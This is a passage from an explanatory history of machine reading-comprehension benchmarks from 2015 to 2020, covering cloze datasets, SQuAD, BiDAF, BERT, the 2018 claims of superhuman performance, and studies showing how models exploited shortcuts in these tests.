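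### The first comparison with simpler methods

Hermann's team compared their networks with two non-neural methods. The first compared the frames (who did what to whom) in the question and the article, and chose the name that filled the matching role. The second, word distance, lined up the gap in the question with each occurrence of a name in the article and measured how far each question word was from the same word in the article. If the article said "the driver lost control of his entity3" and five of those words lined up exactly with the question, entity3 would score very well.

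| Method | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Frame matching | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| Word distance | 50.9% | 55.5% |
| Recurrent network without attention | 57.0% | 62.2% |
| Attentive Reader | 63.0% | 69.0% |
| Impatient Reader | 63.8% | 68.0% |

The Impatient Reader recalculated its attention after every word of the question, but this made almost no difference to its accuracy. Using attention at all raised accuracy by six or seven points.

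The comparison with older methods is less convincing. The frame method depended on a parser that missed many frames, and it did much worse than word distance, which uses no grammar. On CNN, the frame method scored only seven points above the 33.2 percent achieved by always choosing the name that appears most often in the article. The results show that neural networks could learn this task from data, but not that they would have beaten a well-made system of the older kind.

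### The Children's Book Test

*The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Children's Book Test, a similar dataset that researchers at Facebook made from out-of-copyright children's books. The system reads 20 consecutive sentences and fills a gap in the 21st from ten choices. The training set had 669,343 questions from 98 books.

In one example, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that Mr. Cropper dislikes female teachers and will encourage the boys to misbehave. Esther then meets Mr. Cropper, who is charming, and feels relieved. The next sentence is "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little." Either name fits the sentence, and only someone who has followed the story can tell that the answer is Baxter.

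Hill and colleagues removed four kinds of words to see which ones a reader could restore from the sentence alone. Fifteen native English speakers answered a tenth of the test questions, some with the earlier sentences and some without. The table compares their results with those of an LSTM, which predicted words in running text, and a memory network, which stored pieces of the story and searched them for each question. Both models could use the earlier sentences.

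| Missing word | People, last sentence only | People, all 21 sentences | LSTM | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 52.0% | 81.6% | 41.8% | 66.6% |
| Common noun | 64.4% | 81.6% | 56.0% | 63.0% |
| Verb | 71.6% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 69.0% |
| Preposition | 67.6% | 70.8% | 79.1% | 70.3% |

The earlier sentences raised people's scores by 30 points on names, 17 on common nouns and 11 on verbs, but by only three on prepositions, since the choice of "on" or "at" usually depends on the words beside it. Hill and colleagues also describe the wider context as unimportant for verbs, which slightly understates its effect. Each human figure comes from 250 answers, so the gain for prepositions could be chance, but the gain for verbs is probably real.

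The LSTM predicted prepositions better than people did and verbs nearly as well, but the earlier sentences of the story barely helped it. It scored 40.8 percent on names without them and 41.8 percent with them. A program could therefore predict most words of a text very well without keeping track of its characters.

The memory network did best on names and nouns, and its accuracy depended on the size of the pieces of text it stored. It got 31.8 percent of the names right with whole sentences, 43.1 percent with single words, and 49.3 percent with windows of five words around each candidate. The paper's title refers to this middle size being "just right". A training method that pushed the network to pick one window containing the correct answer raised the score to 66.6 percent.

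Hill and colleagues kept the original words to encourage systems that used background knowledge. When they replaced the choices with markers, the memory network's score fell from 66.6 to 58.1 percent on names and from 63.0 to 47.3 percent on common nouns. The drop roughly measures how much the network had relied on knowing the words rather than on following the story.

### A simple classifier and a simpler network

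Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning at Stanford suspected that the news questions were easier than they looked. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, first built a conventional classifier with no neural network. For each name in the article, it used eight kinds of evidence:

- whether the name appears in the article
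- whether it appears in the question
- how often it appears in the article
- where it first appears
- whether the one or two words on either side of it match those around the gap
- how far it is from the question's other words
- whether it shares a sentence with another name or a verb from the question
- whether it has the same grammatical relation to a nearby word as the gap does

The classifier learned to combine these so that the right name ranked first. It scored 67.9 percent on CNN, higher than any of Hermann's networks, and 68.3 percent on the Daily Mail, slightly below the Attentive Reader. On the CNN development questions, removing the matching of neighbouring words lowered its accuracy from 67.1 to 60.5 percent, and removing the frequency of the name lowered it to 63.7. Removing any other single kind of evidence lowered it by no more than two points. Much of the task was therefore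 finding a passage in the article worded like the question.

Chen and colleagues then simplified the Attentive Reader. Their version calculates the weights from q · W pᵢ, where W is a learned matrix that lets any part of the question vector interact with any part of the word vector. It predicts the answer directly from the weighted average r, and considers only names that occur in the article as answers. To their surprise, it scored 73.6 percent on CNN and 76.6 percent on the Daily Mail, seven to ten points better than the original. They thought only the new way of calculating the weights had mattered. Averaging the predictions of five copies of the model raised the scores to 77.6 and 79.2 percent.

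### Reading 100 questions by hand

The most useful part of the study needed no computer. Chen and colleagues picked 100 CNN development questions at random, read them with their articles, and sorted them by what a reader would have to do. This table shows how many questions were in each group and how many each system got right:

| What the question required | Questions | Classifier | Neural network |
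|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the same words around the gap | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word or idea | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Not answerable, because the software had mixed up names | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard even for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 74 |

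In a typical paraphrase question, somebody understands why entity0 won't play at his tournament. In the article, entity3 says that entity0 called him personally to say he would not be playing. The network was better than the classifier mainly at questions like this, where the two sentences have the same meaning in different words. Word vectors have an advantage here because a classifier that looks for identical words has nothing to match.

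The two groups of unusable questions make up a quarter of the sample. One such question asks whose plane crashed because of pilot error and snow, but the article describes a small aircraft carrying several people, each replaced by a numbered marker. Chen and colleagues concluded that a system could not score much above 75 percent without lucky guesses. The network already answered 70 of the 75 usable questions correctly, so a more sophisticated method had little left to gain.

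They had also expected more questions to need several sentences, but found only two that did. A journalist's summary point usually condenses something the article says in one place, so a program mostly had to find the right sentence among about 30.

If a quarter of a 100-question sample is unusable, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 34 percent. The researchers also made the judgements themselves. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced another set of questions about CNN articles, cites their work for the claim that the strongest systems nearly matched people. That is a reasonable inference, but the study did not test how many questions ordinary readers would get right.

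Later scores fit the estimate fairly well. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) lists single-network scores on CNN, which rose from 63.0 percent in 2015 to 73.6 percent for the Stanford network. Most later networks scored between 73 and 75 percent, and the paper's own network, BiDAF, reached 76.9 percent. Differences of about a point between these systems mean little, because Kadlec and colleagues found that the scores of identical networks with different random starting values had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.5 points.

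### Why the datasets mattered anyway

Although a quarter of the questions were unusable, the news sets still had hundreds of thousands of good ones. Chen and colleagues called the sets valuable for training and thought the next step was to use them, and the networks trained on them, to help with harder reading tasks that had fewer examples.

These datasets also drew many new people into reading comprehension research. Bajgar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a new best system was appearing every few weeks. The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) counts the CNN and Daily Mail sets among the milestones of the field. Researchers could now work on the problem without writing grammar rules or scripts, as long as they could train a network on examples that each contained an article, a question and an answer.

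The model designs stayed in use longer than the cloze datasets. BiDAF needed only small changes to switch between cloze questions and SQuAD, where the answer is a span of the passage, and it did well on both. The Attention Sum Reader had already used attention to point to an answer in the text, which is close to marking a span.

Because cloze questions were easy to produce, researchers could also test how much more data would help. Bajgar and colleagues made BookTest, 14 million questions in the style of the Children's Book Test, drawn from thousands of books. It was more than 60 times larger than the parts of the original that it extended. In the months after the Attention Sum Reader appeared, improved designs had raised the best scores on the original test by only one to two points. Training the Attention Sum Reader on BookTest raised its scores by 7 to 15 points, and a combination of several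 copies did better on common nouns than Facebook's human volunteers. However, Bajgar and colleagues ran their own study with people and found that there was still room for improvement.

Phil Blunsom, who worked on the CNN and Daily Mail datasets with Hermann, later discussed their weaknesses. Lecture slides that Jordan Boyd-Graber adapted from Blunsom's credit the datasets with making reading comprehension accessible to machine learning researchers. They also say that the markers reduced the task to multiple choice and added noise, and that treating reading as a large prediction problem is reasonable for building applications but "entirely the wrong way" to evaluate understanding of language. The study of 100 questions directly supports the complaint about markers. The complaint about evaluation is harder to settle from these datasets, because few of their questions needed more than one sentence,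 so they could hardly show whether a network understood a whole article.

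## SQuAD and answers marked in a passage, 2016–2018

In early 2016, a researcher who wanted to train a reading system had to choose between MCTest's 2,640 human-written questions and the far larger sets that programs had made from news and books. A Stanford University team instead paid crowd workers to write ordinary questions, and in June 2016 it released them as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. The dataset has 107,785 questions with answers, about 40 times as many as MCTest (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016).

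### How crowd workers wrote the questions

The team picked 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure based on links between pages. They kept every paragraph of at least 500 characters, 23,215 in all. They then split the data by article, with 80 percent of articles for training, 10 percent for development and 10 percent for testing, so no test paragraph came from an article used in training.

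The rest of the work took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, at $9 an hour:

1. A worker read a paragraph and wrote up to five questions about it in about four minutes.
2. The same worker highlighted the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered each question.
3. For the development and test questions, at least two more workers saw the paragraph and the questions and marked their own answers.

The instructions urged workers to write hard questions in their own words, and the web page disabled copying and pasting. This had some effect. Rajpurkar and colleagues read 192 of the development questions and found that each differed in some way from the sentence that answered it. The grammar differed in 64 percent, 33 percent used a synonym, and 14 percent required more than one sentence of the passage to answer, with some questions counted in several groups.

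The differences were often small, though. One worker asked what the Rankine cycle is sometimes called, and the paragraph says it "is sometimes referred to as a practical Carnot cycle". A program can find that sentence by its shared words without knowing that "called" and "referred to" mean the same thing. Because the workers wrote their questions with the paragraph in front of them, Boyd-Graber's lecture slides describe the task as reverse engineering the annotators rather than understanding language.

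### What the format assumed

Each SQuAD question came with a paragraph that contained the answer, so systems did not have to search for the right paragraph. The answer was one continuous stretch of words, or span. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* represents the paragraph as a list of words t₁ to tₙ and the answer as a run tᵢ to tᵢ₊ₖ within it.

A paragraph of 120 words still contains 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260 possible answer spans, whereas an MCTest question had four options and a CNN article about 26 names. The answers were also more varied than in the news sets, where every answer was a name. About a third of SQuAD's answers were names, a third were other noun phrases such as "property damage", a fifth were dates and numbers, and the rest were mostly adjectives, verb phrases and clauses.

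Restricting answers to spans largely solved the problem that had made TREC's judgements hard to reuse. Only a few spans in a single paragraph can be right, and three people had marked the ones they preferred, so a program could score the answers.

Because every answer had to be a span of the paragraph, SQuAD largely excluded yes-or-no questions, questions that required counting, and questions whose answers were lists spread over several sentences. Systems also never had to recognize that a paragraph lacked the answer, although for 2.6 percent of the development and test questions, at least one of the extra workers thought it did. Stanford added deliberately unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 in 2018.

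### Exact match and token F1

SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the system's answer is the same string as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 is the F1 score for the overlap between the words in the two answers, so it gives partial credit.

Suppose the reference answer is "Mississippi" and a system returns "the Mississippi River". After "the" is dropped, the system's answer has two words, one of which is in the reference:

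- exact match = 0, because the strings differ
- precision = 1/2
- recall = 1/1
- F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 2/3

When a question has several reference answers, the system gets its highest score against any of them. If another worker had marked "Mississippi River", the same response would score 1 on both measures. The final scores are averages over all questions, usually reported as percentages.

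Exact match gives no credit to an answer with one harmless extra word. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words but weights every word equally, so if the reference were "not guilty", the answer "guilty" would score 2/3 despite meaning the opposite.

### Where the human score came from

Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance using the several answers they already had for each test question. They treated the second worker's answer as a system's answer and scored it against the others. This gave 77.0 percent exact match and an F1 of 86.8 on the first version of the test. The better-known figures, 82.3 and 91.2, are for version 1.1, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois.

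The method measures how often two hurried people choose the same words, and there are good reasons to think that it understates what a careful reader can do:

- **Fewer references.** Suppose that the first and third workers mark "Mississippi" and the second marks "the Mississippi River". The second worker fails exact match, since neither of the others agrees. A system that returns "the Mississippi River" passes, because its references include the second worker's answer.
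- **Speed and pay.** The extra workers had a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes, which is 24 seconds and 6 cents per question. They earned nothing more for being right.
- **Unclear questions.** Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) has an example in which one person gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh" and two others marked "Scottish Parliament building". Nobody misread the paragraph, but the human score fell.

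Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most of the mismatches were of this harmless kind, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) also conclude that the score is probably too low, and think the modest pay may have contributed.

A different method can also give a lower figure. *NewsQA* used one that produced a human F1 of only 80.7 on SQuAD. By that standard, machines had caught up with people by December 2016, though nobody claimed that they had.

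### From counting words to a span reader

Rajpurkar and colleagues first tried MCTest's sliding-window baseline with distance, which scored 13.0 percent exact match. They then trained a logistic regression model, a conventional classifier that adds up weighted evidence for each candidate answer. Its 180 million features were mostly pairs of words or paths through a sentence's grammatical structure, and it scored 40.4 percent exact match and an F1 of 51.0.

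The classifier chose the right sentence 79 percent of the time. Most of its errors came from misjudging where in the sentence the answer began and ended. It considered only phrases that a parser had marked as grammatical units, so it could never exactly match the 23 percent of correct answers that were not such units.

Neural readers dropped the parser and learned to predict the two ends of the answer directly. BiDAF, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is a clear example. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, describe a network that works like this:

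1. **Encode both texts.** Each word gets a ready-made word vector, plus one built from its letters to help with rare words. Recurrent networks then read the paragraph and the question in both directions, which gives a vector h for each paragraph word and u for each question word. Before the recurrent networks, the vector for "when" is closest to words such as "after" and "but". Afterwards it is closest to years such as 1945 and 1991.
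2. **Compare every pair of words.** The similarity of paragraph word t and question word j is Sₜⱼ = w · [hₜ; uⱼ; hₜ ∘ uⱼ]. Here w is learned, ∘ multiplies two vectors number by number, and the semicolons join vectors end to end.
3. **Attend from the paragraph to the question.** For each paragraph word, the network turns its row of similarities into weights and averages the question vectors. "Mississippi" might get a vector that mostly reflects "which river".
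4. **Attend from the question to the paragraph.** The network takes each paragraph word's highest similarity to any question word, turns these into weights, and averages the paragraph vectors.
5. **Read again.** Another recurrent network goes through the paragraph, now with the results of both kinds of attention attached to every word.
6. **Predict the ends.** The network gives every word a probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last. It returns the span with the highest product of the two, provided that the end does not come before the start.

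The Attentive Reader of 2015 compressed a whole article into one vector before answering. BiDAF keeps a separate vector for every word until the last step because it answers by pointing to positions in the passage.

Suppose the question is which river people call the Big Muddy, and the last step produces these probabilities:

| Word | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Mississippi | 0.60 | 0.40 |
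| River | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| all other words | 0.05 | 0.05 |

"Mississippi River" scores 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, "Mississippi" scores 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and "the Mississippi River" scores 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. The network returns "Mississippi River", which gets an exact match score of 0 if all three workers marked only "Mississippi".

Half of the 50 BiDAF errors that Seo and colleagues examined were answers with slightly wrong boundaries, such as "1 to 7" where the reference was "articles 1 to 7". Others were misreadings. In one passage, somebody finds a piece of paper on which Luther had written his last statement. Asked what was later discovered written by Luther, BiDAF answered "A piece of paper" instead of "his last statement".

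Seo and colleagues also removed parts of the network to see what each contributed. Exact match on the development questions fell from 67.7 to 57.2 percent without attention from the paragraph to the question, and to 63.6 percent without attention in the other direction. Attention from the paragraph to the question gives each paragraph word's representation information about the question, which probably explains why removing it lowered the score more.

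### What BERT changed

BiDAF was trained on SQuAD's questions, and only its word vectors came from elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* recounts how several groups found in early 2018 that they could first train a whole network to predict words in ordinary text, then adapt it to a particular task. The first step requires no human labels.

BERT, which Google published in October 2018, was the most successful of these networks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it in two stages.

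BERT's first training stage, called pre-training, used 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. A program picked 15 percent of the words (strictly, pieces of words) at random and replaced most of them with a marker, and BERT learned to predict the originals from the words on both sides. Cloze questions, previously used to test reading, thus became a way to teach a network about language in general. BERT also learned to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text.

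In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the team trained the same network on SQuAD. They joined the question and the paragraph into one sequence and added only two vectors, S for starts and E for ends. If Tᵢ is BERT's vector for word i, the score of the span from i to j is S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, and the span with the highest score is the answer. BiDAF chooses spans in much the same way, since adding these scores is equivalent to multiplying the start and end probabilities.

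BERT is a Transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017 that uses attention instead of recurrence. Every word attends to every other word in each layer, so question words and paragraph words attend to each other in both directions from the start, without special layers to connect them. After about half an hour of fine-tuning on one of Google's AI processors, this general-purpose network beat all the methods of matching questions to paragraphs that researchers had designed over the previous two years.

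BERT did much better when it used context from both sides of a word. A version of the same size trained to use only the words to the left scored an F1 of 77.8 on the development questions, compared with 88.5 for the version that used both sides.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from BERT's method and how much from its scale. The larger BERT model had 340 million parameters, compared with 2.6 million for BiDAF. BERT was also pre-trained on Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's paragraphs, so its training data probably included many of the test paragraphs, though not the questions about them.

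### The leaderboard

Anyone could download SQuAD's training and development questions, but Stanford kept the test questions private. Teams submitted their programs, and Stanford ran them on the test and posted the scores on a public ranking. Teams therefore could not train on the test questions or adjust their systems after seeing which ones they got wrong.

TREC had also used questions that no participant had seen, but it ran once a year and needed human assessors. SQuAD's ranking was open all year, and each entry cost almost nothing. According to Valley News, the first outside entry came from Singapore Management University in August 2016, and dozens more followed. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, counted more than 17 teams by April 2017.

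The table shows how fast the scores rose. The figure for July 2017 comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017).

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression, Stanford (version 1.0) | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| By October 2016 | Singapore Management University | – | 70.3 |
| December 2016 | BiDAF, 12 copies combined | 73.3 | 81.1 |
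| July 2017 | Best system at the time | – | 84.7 |
| January 2018 | Alibaba | 82.44 | – |
| January 2018 | Microsoft | 82.65 | – |
| October 2018 | BERT, 7 copies combined | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| | Crowd workers (version 1.1) | 82.3 | 91.2 |

A shared test with reliable scores was clearly useful because researchers could show within weeks that a new idea worked. It attracted large companies as well as universities. In 2018, Kaushik and Lipton described researchers competing, in hundreds of papers, for the top of the rankings on such tests.

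The ranking was less useful for explaining why one system beat another. Devlin and colleagues noted that the top entries had no up-to-date public descriptions and could train on any public data, so a higher rank might come from a better design, more data or more copies of the same network. Declerck and colleagues argue that quick, competitive scoring of this kind leads teams to tune their systems instead of studying their errors.

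### The claims of January 2018

Stanford listed the crowd workers' score alongside the machines', and in January 2018 systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed it on exact match. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, reported that Alibaba's system had scored 82.44 against the crowd workers' 82.304. It also reported that the system had answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, and the hidden test had about 10,000. Alibaba's lead was therefore about 14 questions, and Microsoft's, with a score of 82.65, was about 35.

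The companies had also beaten the crowd workers only on exact match, not on F1. The Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, a system published around that time, had the same exact match score as the crowd workers, 82.3, but its F1 was 88.5 and theirs was 91.2. Both missed an exact match on 17.7 percent of questions. Dividing the F1 points that each earned beyond exact match by that share gives an average F1 of 0.35 on the system's misses and 0.50 on the people's. When people failed to match the reference answer, they were usually close to it, while the system was more often wrong.

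Little of this appeared in the headlines. CNN announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, and other outlets warned that the result put millions of jobs at risk. Some of the enthusiasm came from the companies. Donlon (2018), in *For the First Time, AI Beats Humans at Reading Comprehension*, quotes Alibaba calling it a "great honor to witness the milestone".

Critics objected at once. In a post that The Next Web reprinted, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned of "grossly misleading reports" and said the test showed only that machines could highlight relevant passages. Even Microsoft's Jianfeng Gao told reporters that the machine still failed at some very simple reasoning, according to a story HeraldNet carried.

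SQuAD's creators were equally cautious in a Verge article reprinted on downes.ca. Rajpurkar said many of the systems relied on pattern matching. Liang explained that when a question asks when somebody was born, a program can spot "when" and look for a date. He said even primary-school reading tests were harder because they ask why people did things. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University blamed the media and company publicity, and said the human score was meant to check the dataset's quality, not to measure people's abilities.

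Goldberg is right about what the number measured but a little generous to the dataset's makers. The 2016 paper used the human score as a target to show how much room for improvement remained, and in 2017 the Stanford team described rivalling human-level performance as an open challenge. Journalists who treated the human score as a finishing line were following the researchers' own presentation.

Still, Rajpurkar pointed out that before SQuAD nobody could have said with confidence that computers would ever answer factual questions about a Wikipedia paragraph as well as people did. Liang proposed harder tests as the next step, and he and Robin Jia had already made one by adding a misleading sentence to each paragraph.

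## What the reading scores did and did not show, 2016–2020

While teams competed on SQuAD, other researchers examined what a high place in its ranking meant. They altered the paragraphs, withheld the questions, built deliberately simple models and collected new test questions. The systems they studied all date from before 2021, and current language models read far better, so the experiments are better evidence about the benchmarks than about what machines can do today.

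### One misleading sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang test systems by adding a sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph. The new sentence resembles the question but does not answer it, so the right answer stays the same. One example uses the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with words that have similar word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
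2. It picks a fake answer of roughly the same type as the real one from a prepared list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It joins the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other workers throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

One SQuAD paragraph states that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, an ensemble of BiDAF models answered correctly. Jia and Liang's method then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, and the ensemble changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

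Counting shared words would have avoided this mistake. Apart from words like "in", Elway's sentence shares "38", "Super", "Bowl" and "XXXIII" with the question, while the added one shares only "quarterback" and "Bowl". The mistake probably came from the word vectors, which are similar for 37 and 38, and for XXXIV and XXXIII.

Jia and Liang tested how adding distracting sentences to the passages affected sixteen published systems on 1,000 SQuAD questions, and gave the same questions to crowd workers. The systems' average score with one random sentence added is calculated from the sixteen scores listed in the paper.

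| Change to the paragraph | Systems, average F1 | People, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One sentence, chosen at random from those the workers approved | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| Whichever approved sentence did the most damage | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The paper's headline figure is the 36.4, but the middle row gives a fairer comparison between systems and people, because taking the worst result from up to five attempts lowers the score of anyone who makes occasional mistakes. Adding just one randomly chosen sentence still lowered the systems' score by 29 points, compared with three for people. When the four systems studied most closely went wrong, their answer came from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time.

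They also retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with sentences of this kind, and its score on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the extra sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained network scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for one trained without such sentences. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few particular names as answers.

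Real articles do not contain sentences about the Champ Bowl, but they do contain several dates, quarterbacks and laws. A system that cannot tell a near match from a match will do well only when near matches are rare.

### A reader with two clues

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, suspected that a program could answer many SQuAD questions from two clues that TREC systems had used in 1999, the answer's type and its closeness to the question's words. One question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage mentions building activity in palaces and churches, and a later sentence lists three buildings with their dates in brackets. A careful reader would connect the two sentences, but a program can find "1688-1692" just by looking for a date next to "St. Kazimierz Church".

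The FastQA reader attached two numbers to each word of the paragraph, one for whether the word occurs in the question and one for how similar it is to the question's words. A recurrent network then read the paragraph with these numbers included. FastQA had no layer for comparing every paragraph word with every question word, the part of the network that most designers were working on.

| Reader | F1 on development questions |
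|---|---|
| Stanford's logistic regression | 51.0 |
| Simple network that ignores most word order | 56.2 |
| Recurrent network without the two numbers | 58.2 |
| With only the "occurs in the question" number | 71.8 |
| With both numbers | 74.9 |
| With word vectors built from letters as well (FastQA) | 76.3 |

Marking which passage words also appeared in the question raised the network's score by nearly 14 points. FastQA scored 77.1 on the hidden test, against 77.3 for BiDAF. Adding a comparison layer raised FastQA's score to 78.9 but roughly halved its speed.

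Weissenborn and colleagues then read some of FastQA's answers and found that the two clues accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 mistakes. In one mistake, FastQA was asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature and gave the date of the record high from the same sentence. The mistakes are stronger evidence that FastQA relied on these clues, because a correct answer is usually near the question's words however a model finds it.

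### Hiding the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton tested whether a system needed both the question and the passage. They trained networks on data with one or the other scrambled. Their result for the CNN questions was reassuring, but others were not. The table gives accuracy, except for SQuAD, where it gives F1. Who-did-What is a 2016 cloze dataset made from pairs of news articles.

| Dataset | Both | Question only | Passage only |
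|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |

On one of the bAbI tasks, a network scored 91 percent when given random stories and 93 percent when given the real ones. On 14 of the 20 tasks, a network could score above 50 percent when given the passage without the right question. Papers that credited their scores on such tests to better reading needed this comparison, but few had made it.

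SQuAD did well in Kaushik and Lipton's check, and they called it "unusually carefully-designed". This is consistent with the FastQA result, because a program that searches for a date near "St. Kazimierz Church" gets its search terms from the question and its answer from the paragraph. It would fail their check if either were missing.

SQuAD questions average about 12 words. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues cut them short and tested BiDAF on what remained. Its F1 was 77.2 with whole questions, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with the first two, and 14.9 with only the first. In one example, a paragraph about the hacking of Sony Pictures contained only one date, and BiDAF answered "November 2014" from the word "When".

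They then divided twelve datasets into easy and hard questions. A question was hard if the network scored zero when the question was cut to its first two words, and if the answer was not in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. Only 15.7 percent of SQuAD questions were hard by this definition, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2.

The same method gives odd results on multiple-choice tests. On MCTest, 62 percent of the questions were hard, and the network got 4.3 percent of them right, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. This is partly because the hard questions were those the network had already failed when given only two words, and it tended to choose the same wrong option again.

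Sugawara and colleagues also read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset. In SQuAD, matching words was enough for 59 percent of the usable easy questions and 22 percent of the hard ones, while 23 percent of the easy questions and 48 percent of the hard ones needed outside knowledge. These percentages, based on just over 20 questions in each group, suggest that the hard questions really were harder to read, though some were merely ambiguous.

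### Questions without answers

Stanford researchers responded to criticism of SQuAD with SQuAD 2.0. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) blamed many of the weaknesses on the guarantee that every paragraph contained the answer. As with word overlap, a system only had to rank the candidate answers, not check that the text supported any of them.

For SQuAD 2.0, crowd workers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraphs could not answer. Each question had to be on the paragraph's subject, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, and the name of the act looked like the answer.

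On an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0, a system scores 1 for declining to answer and 0 for anything else. Since 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions were unanswerable, a program that never answered would score 48.9. The best of three existing systems scored 66.3, compared with 85.8 for the same design on the original SQuAD. People scored 89.5, a more reliable figure than the human score on the original SQuAD because it used the majority answer of about five workers instead of one worker's answer.

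Questions that a program had made unanswerable, by pairing them with the wrong paragraph or swapping a word, were much easier for the same systems. But the unanswerable questions that workers wrote also followed patterns. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 41 of 100 sampled questions used an antonym or swapped a name, number or date. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites a 2019 analysis by Mark Yatskar, who found the unanswerable questions generally easy to detect. The workers' questions could be harder than a program's and still have a recognisable style, so both findings can be right.

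### School exams again

RACE used school tests, as Deep Read had, but on a far larger scale. Its questions come from English exams for Chinese middle and high school students. *EMBRACE* (2023) counts 27,933 passages and 97,687 multiple-choice questions in RACE. According to *RACE* (2017), earlier exam collections were far too small to train systems that need a lot of data, partly because experts are expensive.

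The multiple-choice format avoided a limitation of SQuAD, whose answers are spans of the passage. As *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021) points out, a span can hardly answer a question about an author's intentions or about something the text only implies. In Sugawara and colleagues' sample, about a third of the RACE questions required understanding the whole text or terms such as "the author", while none of the SQuAD questions did.

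Multiple choice brought back an older problem, though, because the options give hints. Sugawara and colleagues' network got 42.7 percent of RACE questions right when it had the passage, the options and the whole question, and 36.4 percent when it had only the first word of the question. Most of its accuracy above chance therefore did not depend on the rest of the question.

### Two paragraphs, or one

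HotpotQA, from 2018, contains questions that should require two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. A system receives those two with eight others on similar subjects. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) discuss a question that asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was set up to protect. One paragraph links the reserve, which is in the Congo, to the bonobo, and another gives the bonobo's old name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system can find the answer without using the paragraph about the reserve.

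"Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning" (2019) tested how often HotpotQA questions, which were meant to require combining two paragraphs, could be answered from one. It used a version of BERT that read each paragraph separately and answered from the one that seemed most likely to contain an answer. This model's F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public ranking. Graduate students scored 87.4 on 200 questions with all ten paragraphs, and 82.1 when one of the two essential paragraphs was missing.

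Min and colleagues then read 100 of the questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person or thing:

| What made the question answerable | Questions |
|---|---|
| It did need both paragraphs | 27 |
| The other paragraphs offered no rival of the right type | 35 |
| Part of the question was enough to identify the answer | 26 |
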